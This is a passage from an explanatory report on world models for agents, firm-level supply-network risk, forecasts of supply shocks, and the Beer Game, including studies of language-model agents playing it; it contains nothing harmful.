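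The theorem assumes that the world is finite and fully visible, with fixed rules, and that the agent never randomises and can eventually get from any state to any other. This last assumption excludes permanent damage, such as the extinction of a species. The theorem shows that someone could recover a model from the agent's behaviour, but not that the agent consults that model when it plans.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of these assumptions. The agent may now choose at random and may see only part of the state. If P is the event's true probability and the agent handles goals of up to 2n + 1 steps with at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance of success, the error is at most

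√( 2P(1 − P)L / n ) + 2L/(3n) + 1/n, where L = ln( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) )

For an event with even odds and an agent that achieves 90 percent of the best possible rate, the new bound is 0.19 at 51 steps, compared with 0.11 in the original theorem. At 5,001 steps the two bounds are almost equal, at 0.013 and 0.011. The new bound requires δ to be less than one half, because an agent that chose left or right by tossing a coin would always achieve at least half the best possible rate, and its choices would contain no information.

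Cifuentes also proves that much simpler goals, each with only two ways to succeed, are enough to recover a model from an agent that doesn't randomise. With these goals, the error shrinks faster, in proportion to (log n)/n.

The extension to partial observation is weaker than it sounds. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states and have no deadline. The agent can achieve a goal without knowing it has done so, and after its first move it can wander at random until it has made all its attempts. Only the first move requires any knowledge. Most goals in business and government have deadlines, and Cifuentes warns that the result might fail if speed mattered. Cifuentes also warns that an agent whose goals concern only what it can observe may not need to know the underlying world at all.

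### Three hundred switches

A theorem by Richens and colleagues implies that an agent with too little memory to hold an accurate model of its world's dynamics can't be reliably good at every long task in that world. But an accurate model can need far less memory than the size of the world suggests.

A model that gives a separate probability to every combination of 300 on/off switches needs 2³⁰⁰ − 1 numbers, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A model can use far fewer numbers if the switches form a chain in which each depends only on the one before. The first switch needs one number, its probability of being on. Each of the other 299 needs two, one for when the previous switch is on and one for when it is off. The total is 1 + 2 × 299, or 599 numbers. If the switches do form a chain, this smaller model gives exactly the same probabilities as the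 larger one.

Less tidy systems also allow large savings, as long as each switch depends directly on only a few of the switches before it.

| Earlier switches that each one depends on | Numbers needed, at most |
|---|---|
| 1 | 600 |
| 5 | 9,600 |
| 10 | 307,200 |
| 50 | 3.4 × 10¹⁷ |

A model can therefore be adequate even though it is smaller than the world. The agent will have difficulty if too many parts of the world depend directly on too many others, or if it doesn't know which parts depend on which. A small model can also be hard to use. If the switches form a chain, the agent can pass probabilities from one to the next, but no known method is always fast for tangled networks.

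An agent can also leave out whatever makes no difference to it. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, consider how to build a simulated world for testing a simple robot. The simulation needs only the variables that affect the results of the robot's actions, in just enough detail to work out how they change. It can leave out quantum effects, which the robot can't detect, and most of the planet, which the robot can't reach. In principle, such a reduced world could fool an agent of any intelligence. AI weather models benefit from similarly leaving out small eddies.

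An agent can leave less out of its model as it controls more of the world. A warehouse robot can ignore the price of copper in Chile, but an agent that runs the world's supply chains has to take it into account.

An agent can look up some facts when it needs them. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and a shopkeeper can check the shelf instead of remembering how much flour is left. But an agent can't look up the consequences of an action it hasn't taken yet.

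### How a routine shrinks the world

The model an agent needs also depends on how the agent behaves. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, give an example with a single hidden switch. The agent can either "reset" the switch, which sets it by a fair coin toss, or "hold" it, which leaves it unchanged. After either action, the agent gets a noisy reading of the switch.

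Suppose the readings are right 80 percent of the time. If the first reading after a reset is "on", the chance that the switch is on is 80 percent. If the agent holds and reads "on" again, the chance rises to 94 percent, and after a third "on" it is 98.5 percent. It rises with every further "on" but never reaches 100 percent. Each of these values gives a different prediction for the next reading, so a model that covers every possible sequence of actions needs infinitely many states, even though the world contains only one switch.

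The agent can instead follow a fixed routine, holding once or twice after each reset before resetting again. It never holds more than twice in a row, so only a few levels of confidence can arise. Baltieri and colleagues show that six states are then enough. Five describe the situations that occur, and the sixth stands for any action outside the routine.

An agent can use this on purpose by choosing routines that keep its surroundings easy to predict, as a pinball professional does by catching the ball on a flipper. But the six-state model can't predict what would happen if the agent held ten times in a row, because all such sequences lead to the sixth state, which gives no prediction. An agent that must be ready for any goal needs those predictions, and in this example making them exactly takes infinitely many states. It could approximate them with a finite number, because after a long run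 of identical readings, one more hardly changes the prediction.

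## National supply networks: what a model misses without firm-level data

A model of 300 switches can be small if each switch depends on only a few others and the modeller knows which ones. Similarly, a typical firm buys from only a tiny fraction of the firms in its country, but for most of the world nobody has a list of who buys from whom.

### What a complete map would contain

To predict what happens when a factory burns down, a model needs to include the factory's customers, what each of them was buying, how much of it they have in stock and where else they could get it. It needs the same information about the customers' customers, and about the suppliers that have just lost a buyer. *Building an alliance to map global supply networks* (Pichler, Diem and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the global network has more than 300 million firms and about 13 billion supply links.

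For most of the past century, economists had only input-output tables, which divide an economy into a few hundred industries at most and show how much each buys from the others. Value-added tax (VAT) now provides much better data, because some tax offices record individual sales between firms. Researchers have used these records to map nearly all domestic trade between firms in eleven countries, including Belgium, Chile, Kenya and Turkey, and in several Indian states.

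*Inferring firm-level supply chain networks with realistic systemic risk* (Fessina, Cimini and colleagues, 2024) uses a map of Ecuador's supply network built from VAT records. *Estimating the loss of economic predictability from aggregating firm-level production networks* (Diem, Borsos and colleagues, 2023) uses a map of Hungary's network, also built from VAT records, and gives figures for Belgium. The map of Japan's network in *Disruption Risk Evaluation on a Large-scale Production Network with Establishments and Products* (Inoue and Todo, 2024) comes from a research company that surveys firms about their main suppliers and customers.

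| | Firms | Links | Links per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| World (estimate) | 300 million | 13 billion | 43 |
| Japan | 1,520,605 | 5,860,726 | 4 |
| Belgium | 0.8 million | 17.3 million | 22 |
| Hungary | 243,399 | 1,104,141 | 5 |
| Ecuador | 60,488 | 2,189,066 | 36 |

These four countries together account for less than 1 percent of the world's firms and about 0.2 percent of its links. The number of links per firm varies so much partly because surveys mostly record main partners and some tax records omit small transactions.

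Even a complete map of VAT transactions between firms lacks most of what the model needs. A tax record may show that a carmaker paid a supplier two million euros, but not that the money bought airbag sensors, that the carmaker has nine days' supply left, or that approving another supplier would take months. Researchers usually assume that each firm makes a single product, inferred from its industry code, and that any other firm with the same code could replace it.

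Inoue and Todo tried to fill in some of this missing detail for Japanese manufacturing. They used a census to find out which plants each firm owns and which of 2,396 products each plant makes. They counted an input as necessary for a product if more than half of the plants making that product could have received it from their firm's suppliers. Applying this rule and searching for the fewest supplying plants cut about 19 million possible links between plants to 919,982. Nobody can check those links, because no data exist on which plant supplies which. The map of plants did reveal an error in simpler maps, which place every firm at its headquarters. Disruptions that start in Tokyo seem to spread further than those that start elsewhere on the simpler maps, but not on the map of plants.

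Greater intelligence would help an agent make better guesses about the missing data, but the main obstacle is access. A firm knows its direct suppliers and customers but very little beyond that. Tax offices keep their VAT records confidential, and the United States has no VAT. Pichler and colleagues estimate that the EU could map firms responsible for nearly 20 percent of world GDP by combining its members' records, but they don't expect regions on bad terms to share data in the foreseeable future.

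### How one failure spreads

Diem, Borsos and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks*, built a way to score how much damage each firm's failure would do. They divide a firm's inputs into essential and non-essential ones. A tyre maker can't work without rubber, but it can do without consultants for a while. If e₁, e₂ and so on are the shares of each essential input that still arrive, and n is the share of non-essential inputs, the firm can produce this fraction of its normal output:

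min( e₁, e₂, …, β + (1 − β)n )

β is the fraction it could produce with no non-essential inputs at all. A tyre maker that gets 60 percent of its rubber, 90 percent of its steel cord and none of its consulting, with β at 0.8, produces 60 percent of its normal output. The scarcest input sets the limit, and the other shortages make no further difference.

To score a firm, the simulation sets that firm's output to zero. Its customers lose an input, although they can replace most of it if the failed firm had only a small share of its market. Its suppliers lose a buyer and cut their own production. Each of these firms then affects its own customers and suppliers in the same way, and the simulation repeats the calculation until output stops changing. The firm's score is the share of the network's total output lost by then.

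Diem and colleagues scored 91,595 Hungarian firms using 2017 data. Of these, 99.8 percent scored below 1 percent, but 32 firms each scored about 23 percent. About two thirds of the 32 depend on one another so heavily that if one stops, they all do, which is why their scores are nearly equal. The rest supply those firms.

A firm's size is a good guide to its risk score on average, accounting for about 90 percent of the variation on a logarithmic scale. But the scores of similarly sized firms can differ by a factor of up to 10,000. The 32 riskiest firms include both large and very small ones, so a regulator who watched only the largest firms would miss some of them.

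The 23 percent figure is less reliable because it assumes that nobody replaces the failed firm and depends on which inputs count as essential. If every input is essential, 66 firms have scores of about 42 percent, and if none is, there is no such group. In Ecuador, Fessina and colleagues used a 2008 map without the smaller links and found that the failure of any one of the ten riskiest firms would cut output by 40 to 50 percent. A study of the fuller 2015 map found 64 firms whose individual failures would each cut output by more than 80 percent.

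That study, *Catastrophic disruption cascades driven by the nonlinearity of systemic risk* (Fialkowski, Havlin and Thurner, 2026), mainly examines what happens when several firms fail at once. The total damage is usually close to the sum of what each failure would cause alone, but it can be far greater when two suppliers that could have replaced each other both fail. In Ecuador's shellfish trade, losing one cargo-handling firm would reduce output by 6.5 percent and losing another would reduce it by 0.2 percent, but losing both would reduce it by 35 percent. In the worst case in the whole economy, two firms whose separate failures would stop 0.36 percent of production would stop 94 percent if they failed together, which is 257 times as much.

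Such pairs are hard to find because the country has about 100,000 firms and therefore billions of pairs. Fialkowski and colleagues simulated two million random pairs. Only 0.14 percent did more than four times the expected damage, and none of these would badly disrupt the economy. Another search, which knocks out hundreds of firms at once and then narrows the set, found 28 pairs that would each stop more than 90 percent of production. It may have missed others.

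### Why industry totals mislead

Input-output tables are available for almost every large economy, so it matters how much a forecaster loses by relying on them. The 2023 study by Diem and colleagues begins with an imaginary economy of eleven firms. Three of the firms make steel and two make parts. One parts maker sells only to carmakers and the other only to fridge makers. The first steelmaker supplies only the car-parts maker, the second supplies only the fridge-parts maker, and the third supplies both. The first and second steelmakers each produce a quarter of the steel.

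If either of these two burns down, steel output falls by 25 percent, and an industry-level model can't tell the two accidents apart.

| Loss of output | Steel | Parts | Cars | Fridges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First steelmaker fails | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| Second steelmaker fails | 25% | 25% | 0% | 33% |
| Industry-level model, either accident | 25% | 25% | 12.5% | 16.7% |

The industry-level model gives the average of the two accidents, so it is wrong about cars and fridges in both. These errors would tend to cancel out over many accidents if all responses were proportional, but they don't when a firm's scarcest input limits its output. If one of two equal bakeries loses all its flour and the other loses all its yeast, neither can bake anything. An industry-level model combines them into one bakery with half the usual flour and half the usual yeast, and predicts half the usual bread.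 This assumes that the bakeries will share their remaining ingredients, so the model tends to underestimate losses.

To measure the error, Diem and colleagues simulated the first months of the pandemic on the supply network of 243,399 Hungarian firms. They estimated the shock to each firm from the fall in its number of employees between January and May 2020, so a firm that lost 20 percent of its staff started the simulation with 80 percent of its capacity. The economy lost 11.5 percent of its output when these shocks spread from firm to firm, and 9.6 percent when they spread between 86 industries.

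The researchers then created 1,000 alternative versions of the shock. In each version every industry lost exactly as much capacity as before, but the losses fell on different firms within it. The industry-level model estimated a loss of 9.6 percent every time. The firm-level model's estimates ranged from 10.5 to 15.3 percent, depending on whether the shock hit firms that many others relied on. The industry-level figure was too low by 18.7 percent on average and by 37.1 percent in the worst case. The errors for single industries were larger, ranging from 60 percent too low for electronics to 150 percent too high for a branch of finance.

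These errors are differences between two simulations, so they don't show that the firm-level model is right. Hungary's GDP fell by 14.2 percent in the second quarter of 2020, which is in the same range, but GDP measures something different from total output, and the map contains no imports or exports. The comparison does show how much information is lost when firms are combined into totals. Leaving out detail improves AI weather models because they need only the average effect of countless eddies, whereas a country may have only one maker of a crucial part.

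### Rebuilding the network from totals

Where nobody has recorded the links, researchers can try to infer them. Most methods treat trade a little like gravity, in that large firms are more likely to be connected than small ones. In the most accurate method that Fessina and colleagues tested, the probability that a seller supplies a buyer is

p = zSB / (1 + zSB)

S is the seller's total sales and B is the amount the buyer spends on the seller's industry. The method sets z for each industry so that the expected number of links is correct. If zSB is 1, the two firms have a 50 percent chance of being linked, and if the buyer spent ten times as much on that industry, the chance would be 91 percent. The method then gives each link a value so that the firms' totals are correct on average.

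Fessina and colleagues hid Ecuador's real links, generated 1,000 networks this way and calculated each firm's average risk score. These averages had a correlation of about 0.8 with the scores from the real network, and the method identified seven of the ten riskiest firms. It did about as well when it estimated each firm's spending by industry from input-output tables. But it still needed each firm's total sales and purchases and the number of links in each industry, which are not public in most countries.

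*Reconstructing Large-Scale Production Networks* (Bhattathiripad and Veetil, 2026) generates networks of firms using only an input-output table and published statistics on how many firms of each size an industry has. Generating an American network with 6.46 million firms and 340 million links took about four hours on a single workstation. To check the method, Bhattathiripad and Veetil generated a Japanese network in the same way and compared it with the real one. In the real network, the share of firms with more than k customers falls roughly in proportion to k^(−1.3), so multiplying k by ten reduces the share to about a twentieth. In the generated network, the exponent was between −1.5 and −1.2.

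That check shows that the generated economy has the right general shape. It doesn't show that any particular firm buys from the right suppliers, and the generated firms don't correspond to named companies. An economist could use such a network to estimate how often a single failure causes a national crisis, but not to find out which factory needs a backup supplier.

Incomplete maps also appear to distort risk in the generated networks. Links worth less than 1 percent of a buyer's spending provide at least 88 percent of the routes to customers' customers, and surveys of main suppliers miss most of these links. According to Bhattathiripad and Veetil, a map with only the major links can overstate the damage from the worst failures tenfold or more. This is another reason to use the Hungarian and Ecuadorian scores to rank firms rather than predict losses.

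### The 2011 earthquake in Japan

The earthquake and tsunami that hit Japan in March 2011 provided a test on a real economy. The damage was concentrated in four prefectures that produced less than 5 percent of the country's output, and researchers already had data on which firms elsewhere traded with firms there.

Vasco Carvalho and three colleagues published the results in 2021. Among firms outside the disaster area, they compared those that had a supplier or customer inside it to similar firms that had neither. In the year after the disaster, sales growth was 3 to 4 percentage points lower for firms with a supplier in the area and about 3 points lower for firms with a customer there. Firms two or more links away also suffered, but less. Carvalho and his colleagues used a model to add up the damage and estimated that the disaster reduced Japan's growth that year by 0.47 percentage points.

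The study confirms that disruptions travel in both directions along supply links, as the risk scores assume. It also shows that a real economy can absorb much of a shock within a year. Industrial production fell by about 15 percent in March 2011 but recovered most of that loss by the summer. So a score that assumes no replacement describes the first weeks of a crisis better than the year as a whole.

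Carvalho and colleagues measured the spread only after it had happened. Researchers have since used the Japanese map to estimate the effects of a future earthquake. According to Pichler and colleagues, these researchers put the chance of a 2.2 percent recession at more than 10 percent if an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more strikes the Tōkai region. Seismologists consider such an earthquake likely in the coming decades. The forecast can help a government prepare even though it gives no date.

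### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026

On 28 February 2026, war broke out between Iran and the United States and Israel, and tankers soon stopped passing through the Strait of Hormuz. Economists had to forecast the effects of losing almost 20 percent of the world's oil, at least three times the share lost in any earlier crisis. *What the closure of the Strait of Hormuz means*, published that March by Kilian, Plante and Richter, presented scenarios for closures of different lengths.

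| Length of closure | Highest oil price | Effect on world growth in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | $98 | −0.2 points |
| Two quarters | $115 | −0.3 points |
| Three quarters | $132 | −1.3 points |

In April the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast world growth of 3.1 percent for 2026 if the Iran war was short. Growth would fall to 2.5 or 2 percent under two worse scenarios, according to Axios's *Iran war "halted" global economic momentum and fueled inflation, IMF warns* (2026). ASCII (2026), an Austrian institute that studies supply chains, simulated the movements of individual ships during closures of the Strait of Hormuz lasting 14, 28 and 56 days. The researchers expected little harm from the shortest closure but disproportionate damage after four weeks, as delays cascaded through supply chains, according to Down To Earth's *Prolonged closure of the Strait of Hormuz could severely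 disrupt global supply*.

The disruption lasted much longer than eight weeks, and world growth hardly changed. In October the IMF still expected growth of 3.1 percent for the year, although the war had dragged on and oil cost more than $100 a barrel (Lawder, 2026, *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*). Some countries suffered badly, including Nigeria, where fuel prices rose by nearly 50 percent. But the global cascade that the longer scenarios might have led people to fear did not happen.

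The Council on Foreign Relations' *Crude Calculations* attributes this to several cushions. The market had started the year with a surplus. Rich countries released 273 million barrels from emergency stocks, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sent oil through pipelines that bypass the strait. The biggest surprise was that China cut its seaborne crude imports by more than five million barrels a day, or over 40 percent.

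Kilian and colleagues' model may have been sound, because the loss of nearly 20 percent they modeled never fully reached the market. They had noted that a Saudi pipeline could carry about a fifth of the missing oil, and China's cut equaled roughly another quarter. They estimated that halving the shortfall would reduce the effect on annualized growth in the first quarter of the closure from −2.9 to −1.6 percentage points. They couldn't have calculated China's decision from data on oil flows. The outcome isn't a clean test of any of the forecasts, because heavy investment in AI also raised growth.

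The emergency stocks could work without anyone predicting the war. In 1974, after an earlier oil crisis, governments set up the system for releasing them, and it protects against large interruptions whatever their cause.

### Simulating a whole economy

Such forecasts can be accurate. In May 2020 Anton Pichler, the complexity scientist Doyne Farmer and colleagues used a model of Britain's first pandemic lockdown to predict that second-quarter GDP would be 21.5 percent below its level at the end of 2019. The first official estimate was 22.1 percent. Their model tracked each industry's stocks of every input, and they used a survey of industry analysts to decide which inputs were essential.

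This model divided the economy into only a few dozen industries, which seems to contradict the Hungarian results. The likely explanation is that a lockdown closes every pub and theatre at once, so a model loses little by not distinguishing individual firms. The distinction would matter much more after a fire at a single chip factory. Diem and colleagues acknowledge the success of industry-level models, but add that firm-level models are much harder to calibrate because they require estimates of how a shock affects hundreds of thousands of firms.

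Agent-based models simulate individual firms and households, each of which follows simple rules for what to buy, produce and charge. In 2023 Sebastian Poledna and three colleagues published one for Austria with millions of simulated agents. It forecast GDP and other national totals about as well as standard economic models, and its detail also allowed forecasts for each industry.

In his 2024 book *Making Sense of Chaos*, Farmer argues for much larger simulations of the economy. Standard economic models usually assume that people plan well and that markets settle into balance. He would instead simulate how firms and households actually behave, and let booms and crises emerge from their interactions. He cites weather forecasting as a precedent, because it improved over decades as meteorologists gained better data and faster computers.

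The comparison is weaker in one respect because firms, unlike air, change their links in response to trouble. When Fialkowski and colleagues repeated their search on Ecuador's 2010 network, only three of the dangerous pairs of firms from 2015 reappeared. The search finds only some of the pairs, so the true overlap may be larger, but old network data is a poor guide to which combinations of firms are dangerous today.

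*Resilient-to-Fragile Transition and Excess Volatility in Supply Chain Networks* (2026) models an economy in which firms can switch suppliers. Without switching, the model economy has a threshold at which it changes from absorbing disruptions to collapsing. The threshold disappears if firms have enough alternative suppliers for each critical input and switch before the crisis has fully developed. A firm that has never looked for a second supplier may be unable to switch in time. Even when firms switch quickly, low inventories make output more volatile.

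Thresholds like this are one reason the physicist Jean-Philippe Bouchaud thinks economists should use agent-based models to explore scenarios instead of making precise forecasts. Near a threshold, a small error in a quantity that nobody measures well, such as how many days of stock firms hold, can determine whether the simulated economy recovers or collapses. A forecast of next year's GDP from such a model would mean little. But a government could run the model with many different settings to discover a kind of crisis it had not thought of and find out which changes prevent it.

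Some of those changes can be made without knowing which firm will fail. Diem and colleagues suggest adding backup suppliers for the riskiest firms, and *Systemic risk mitigation in supply chains through network rewiring* (2025) looks for ways to lower total risk by changing who supplies whom. Recalculating the risk after every change was too slow for a whole country, so the researchers worked on groups of about 1,000 firms. To do this for a real economy, a planner would need an up-to-date map of its supply links and the power to change them.

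## The Beer Game: delays, feedback and AI agents in a supply chain

In the Beer Game, a classroom simulation from the early 1960s, four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory that supply a single product. Most teams lose control of their stocks, even though customer demand changes only once and everyone knows from the start who buys from whom. A planner who wants to make a country's supply network safer has to work that out first.

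### From four cases a week to eight

Each week, every player receives a delivery from the next station up the chain, ships beer to the next station down and decides how much to order. Orders take time to travel up the chain and beer takes time to travel down it, so a delivery arrives at least three weeks after the player orders it, and later if the supplier has run out. Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and each case owed to a customer costs $1. The team wants the lowest total cost, but the players may not talk, and only the retailer sees what consumers buy.

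Customers buy four cases a week at first. In week 5 they start buying eight, and they keep buying eight until the game ends.

In *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1987, published in a journal in 1989), Sterman analysed 11 games with 44 players, from undergraduates to senior executives. On average, the factory's orders rose from 4 cases a week to a peak of 32, about 15 weeks after customer demand changed. A typical station fell 35 cases behind on its deliveries, and a few weeks later it had 40 cases more than it could sell quickly. The average team's costs were ten times those of a simple ordering rule that used only the information each player could see. The results probably make the players look better than they were, because Sterman dropped games with bookkeeping errors and the worst teams made slightly more of them.

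The bullwhip effect is the tendency of orders to fluctuate more the further up the supply chain they are from the customer. According to *The Bullwhip Effect*, by Chen, Drezner and colleagues, executives at Procter & Gamble coined the term when they looked at sales of Pampers. Parents bought nappies at a fairly constant rate, but retailers' orders fluctuated, and the orders that reached Procter & Gamble fluctuated even more.

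After each game, Sterman's players drew what they thought customers had bought. Most drew a wave that rose to between 12 and 40 cases and then fell. They blamed the customers for their losses, and some didn't believe the true figures when they saw them.

### Forgetting the beer on order

Sterman found that one rule accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in a typical player's orders:

order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × supply line)

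If the result is negative, the player orders nothing. Stock is the beer on hand minus the beer owed, and the supply line is the beer ordered but not yet received. α is the share of any shortfall the player tries to make up each week. β is the share of the supply line the player takes into account, and it averaged only 0.34. Sterman compares a player with a β of zero to a hungry diner who orders another dinner each time the waiter passes, because the first hasn't arrived.

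One factory manager had an α of 0.65 and a β of zero. If such a manager is 20 cases short and new beer takes three weeks to arrive, the manager orders 13 extra cases in each of those weeks, so 39 extra cases arrive to fill a gap of 20. In the actual game, this factory's stock later reached 69 cases. A manager with α and β both equal to 1, the best values in Sterman's simulations, would order the 20 cases once and then wait.

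Feedback control can steady a chaotic map or hold a simulated climate near a target, but in the beer game it causes the swings in orders. The players measure their stock accurately every week and correct it, but the stock doesn't yet show the effect of their earlier corrections. They need to remember a little about their own past orders more than they need a better forecast. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect and the Observed Value of Inventory* (2006), Croson and Donohue told all the players how likely each level of customer demand was and removed the usual business reasons for uneven orders. The bullwhip effect persisted, which confirmed that uncertainty about demand isn't the whole problem. However, Fu and Gonzalez found that players improved significantly when they played the game repeatedly.

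### Chaos with constant customers

Under some ordering rules of Sterman's form, orders never stop fluctuating. *Beer Game Order Policy Optimization Using Genetic Algorithms* (Bosch Pagans, Strozzi and Zaldívar Comenges, 2005) credits *Deterministic Chaos in the Beer Production-Distribution Model* (Mosekilde and Larsen, 1988) with first showing that a model of the game can be chaotic. Customers in the standard game buy a constant eight cases a week after the one change in demand, so the endless fluctuations come entirely from the stations' orders. *Complex behaviour in a production–distribution model* reports that realistic settings can produce regular cycles, chaos and even hyperchaos, in which small differences grow in more than one direction.

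In *Nonlinear dynamic phenomena in the beer model*, Mosekilde and Laugesen attribute the model's nonlinearity to the rule that quantities can't be negative. Without that rule, the model would be linear, and an unstable chain's swings would grow forever. Because orders can't fall below zero, the swings stop growing, but the underlying instability remains, so the chain keeps fluctuating.

The managers of a chaotic supply chain can remove the chaos by ordering differently, whereas a weather forecaster can't change how air flows. Sterman's best ordering rule has the same form as the bad ones, with different values of α and β.

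### How much each station amplifies

Even a station that counts its whole supply line can amplify orders if it keeps revising its forecast. Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000) calculated the size of this effect in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*. In their model, a station forecasts demand by averaging the last p periods. Each period, it orders enough to reach a target stock that covers the forecast demand over the delivery delay of L periods.

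The order has two parts. The station replaces what it has just sold, and it adds or subtracts any change in its target. As the average moves forward one period, the newest figure enters and the oldest drops out, so the target changes by L/p times the difference between them. The order is therefore

(1 + L/p) × newest demand − (L/p) × oldest demand

If demand in one period is independent of demand in the others, the variance of the orders divided by the variance of demand is

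(1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

With a delay of two periods and an average over four, this is 1.5² + 0.5², or 2.5. The next station treats these orders as its own demand and amplifies them again. Over four stations, the variance grows at least 2.5⁴-fold, or about 39-fold.

If all the stations can see what customers buy, they can forecast from that instead of from one another's orders, and the variance no longer multiplies from station to station. The formula still applies, but L becomes the total delay between the customer and the station's supplier. For the fourth station, L is eight periods, which gives 1 + 4 + 8 = 13.

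| Station | Variance if each sees only the orders it receives | Variance if all see customer demand |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Wholesaler | 6.3 | 5 |
| Distributor | 15.6 | 8.5 |
| Factory | 39.1 | 13 |

The figures are multiples of the variance of customer demand, and all are minimums. A station that also revises its safety stock as its forecast errors change will usually amplify the variance more.

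Sharing the data removes two thirds of the variance at the factory, but shorter delays would help more. Cutting each delay from two periods to one would reduce the factory's figure from 39 to 7 without any sharing. Averaging over 20 periods instead of four would reduce it to 2.2, but stations would then respond slowly to a lasting change in demand like the one in the game.

The formula sometimes gives a negative order, so the calculation assumes that stations can return surplus stock free of charge. Chen and colleagues report similar results from simulations without this assumption. They also find less amplification when high demand tends to follow high demand. Real firms also order unevenly when they save up orders to fill a truck, buy extra during a sale, or ask for more than they need because they expect a supplier to ration.

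### One controller for the whole chain

In 1960 Andrew Clark and Herbert Scarf proved how a single controller should run a chain like this. For each station, the controller adds the station's own stock to all the stock further down the chain, including goods in transit, and subtracts what the chain owes its customers. Whenever this total falls below the station's target, the station orders the difference.

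The proof also gives an easy way to calculate the best targets. The controller first finds the retailer's best target as if its supplier never ran out. It then adds the cost that a shortage at the wholesaler would impose on the retailer to the wholesaler's own costs, finds the wholesaler's best target, and continues up the chain. If each of the four stocks can take 100 values, a controller without the theorem would need to find the best decision for each of 100 million combinations, even ignoring goods in transit. With Clark and Scarf's theorem, it solves four problems of about 100 values each.

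If the targets stay fixed, every station orders what customers have just bought. The factory's orders then vary no more than customer demand, whereas they vary 13 times as much as demand when the stations share data but keep re-estimating demand. The improvement is possible because Clark and Scarf's controller is given the probability of each level of demand, and those probabilities don't depend on what customers bought before. In the Beer Game, customers double their purchases without warning, so even a perfect controller would have to detect the change and set new targets.

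The theorem also assumes fixed delays, unlimited capacity, customers who wait when the shop is out of stock, and costs proportional to quantity, except that the top of the chain may have a fixed ordering cost. It requires a chain without branches because, when one warehouse serves several shops, the controller also has to decide how to divide scarce stock between them, and the problem can no longer be split exactly into smaller ones.

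A central planner can also design the ordering rules and leave the stations to apply them. Bosch Pagans and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly combines and alters the best solutions found, to choose the α and β that gave the lowest total cost over 60 weeks. The cost was €2,972.50 when all the stations had to use the same values and €1,056 when each could have its own. Some of this gap probably comes from a poor search in the first case, because the algorithm settled on a β of 0.016, while an earlier analysis had put the best shared value near 0.6. The planner also had the advantage of tuning the rules on the same change in demand they would face.

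### Language models as players

Researchers have recently replaced the players with large language models. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek and GPT models play a game in which customers were equally likely to buy any number of cases from 0 to 8. When the same kind of model ran every station, order variance grew by 74 to 82 percent along the chain. The median variance fell by 10 to 41 percent, depending on the models, when the agents could see one another's stocks and backlogs.

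*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of AI agents with teams of Georgia Tech students. A separate agent ran each station and saw only that station's situation. In some versions, the researchers also told every agent what customers were buying that week, limited how much each agent could spend, or did both. The table gives the average cost of a 20-week game.

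| Model | No help | Shared demand | Spending limit | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 | 4,383 | 4,351 | – |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 1,765 | 1,608 | 1,596 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,080 | 1,559 | 1,235 | 1,063 |
| Qwen | 728 | 678 | 708 | 652 |

The student teams averaged 3,207, so the best AI setup cost 80 percent less. (Long and colleagues call the winning model Qwen-3 4B in their text and Qwen2.5 3B in their detailed results. Both are small enough to run on a laptop.)

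The 80 percent figure exaggerates the difference between the AI agents and a typical student team, because a few teams with very high costs raised the student average. The median student team spent 1,735, less than GPT-5 mini spent without help. The best student team spent 695.5, only slightly more than the best AI setup. The Qwen agents were much better than the students at avoiding very high costs. One student team, which the researchers left out of the average, had a cost of 208,920.

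More information didn't always help. GPT-4o mini's costs fell by 69 percent when it received five weeks of demand history and an analysis of how much demand varied, but the more advanced models did worse with this information than with the current week's demand alone. Data on stocks and deliveries at other stations helped little and often worsened the bullwhip effect, whereas Jiang and colleagues found that similar data reduced it. The two studies used different models, instructions and demand patterns, so it isn't clear why their results differ.

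### Thirty identical games

Long and colleagues also ran the same 25-week game 30 times with each of three models. Only the randomness in the models' answers changed between runs. GPT-5 mini's costs averaged 3,927 but reached 8,644 in the worst run, while Qwen's averaged 1,585 and reached 2,847. Even when customers bought four cases every week, the agents' orders differed more between runs at stations further up the chain and in later weeks.

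A common remedy for erratic answers is to ask the model the same question several times and use the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and with 100 answers per order, but the runs differed about as much as before. They conclude that the problem lay in the agents' underlying way of ordering. Like Sterman's players, the models overreacted to backlogs or failed to account for beer already on order.

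Further training fixed much of this. The Qwen model played many simulated games with random demand, and the training made it more likely to repeat decisions that led to lower costs. A single model learned from all four stations' play, and each station then received its own copy. On the standard game, the average cost fell from 1,585 to 952 and the worst from 2,847 to 1,353. Among student teams that played for 25 weeks, the lowest cost was 1,582.5.

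When the researchers instead trained a separate model for each station on that station's own costs, the chain did worse than with no training. They attribute this to the lack of a shared goal. But in their most successful version of joint training, they also scored each decision only by the later costs of the station that made it, so the advantage may have come mainly from training one model on all four stations' experience. After joint training, each copy of the model still had information only about its own station, so the copies weren't a single agent. Training had given them compatible policies, which were enough to coordinate them without messages.

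A spending limit is much simpler. It reduced the untrained Qwen agents' average cost by 22 percent and their worst cost by 45 percent in the 25-week game, because an agent that overreacted couldn't place an enormous order. The researchers set the limit at twice the customers' total demand, which they knew beforehand. A real firm would have to guess that demand, and a limit that was too tight would stop it from responding to a surge.

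### A typhoon warning

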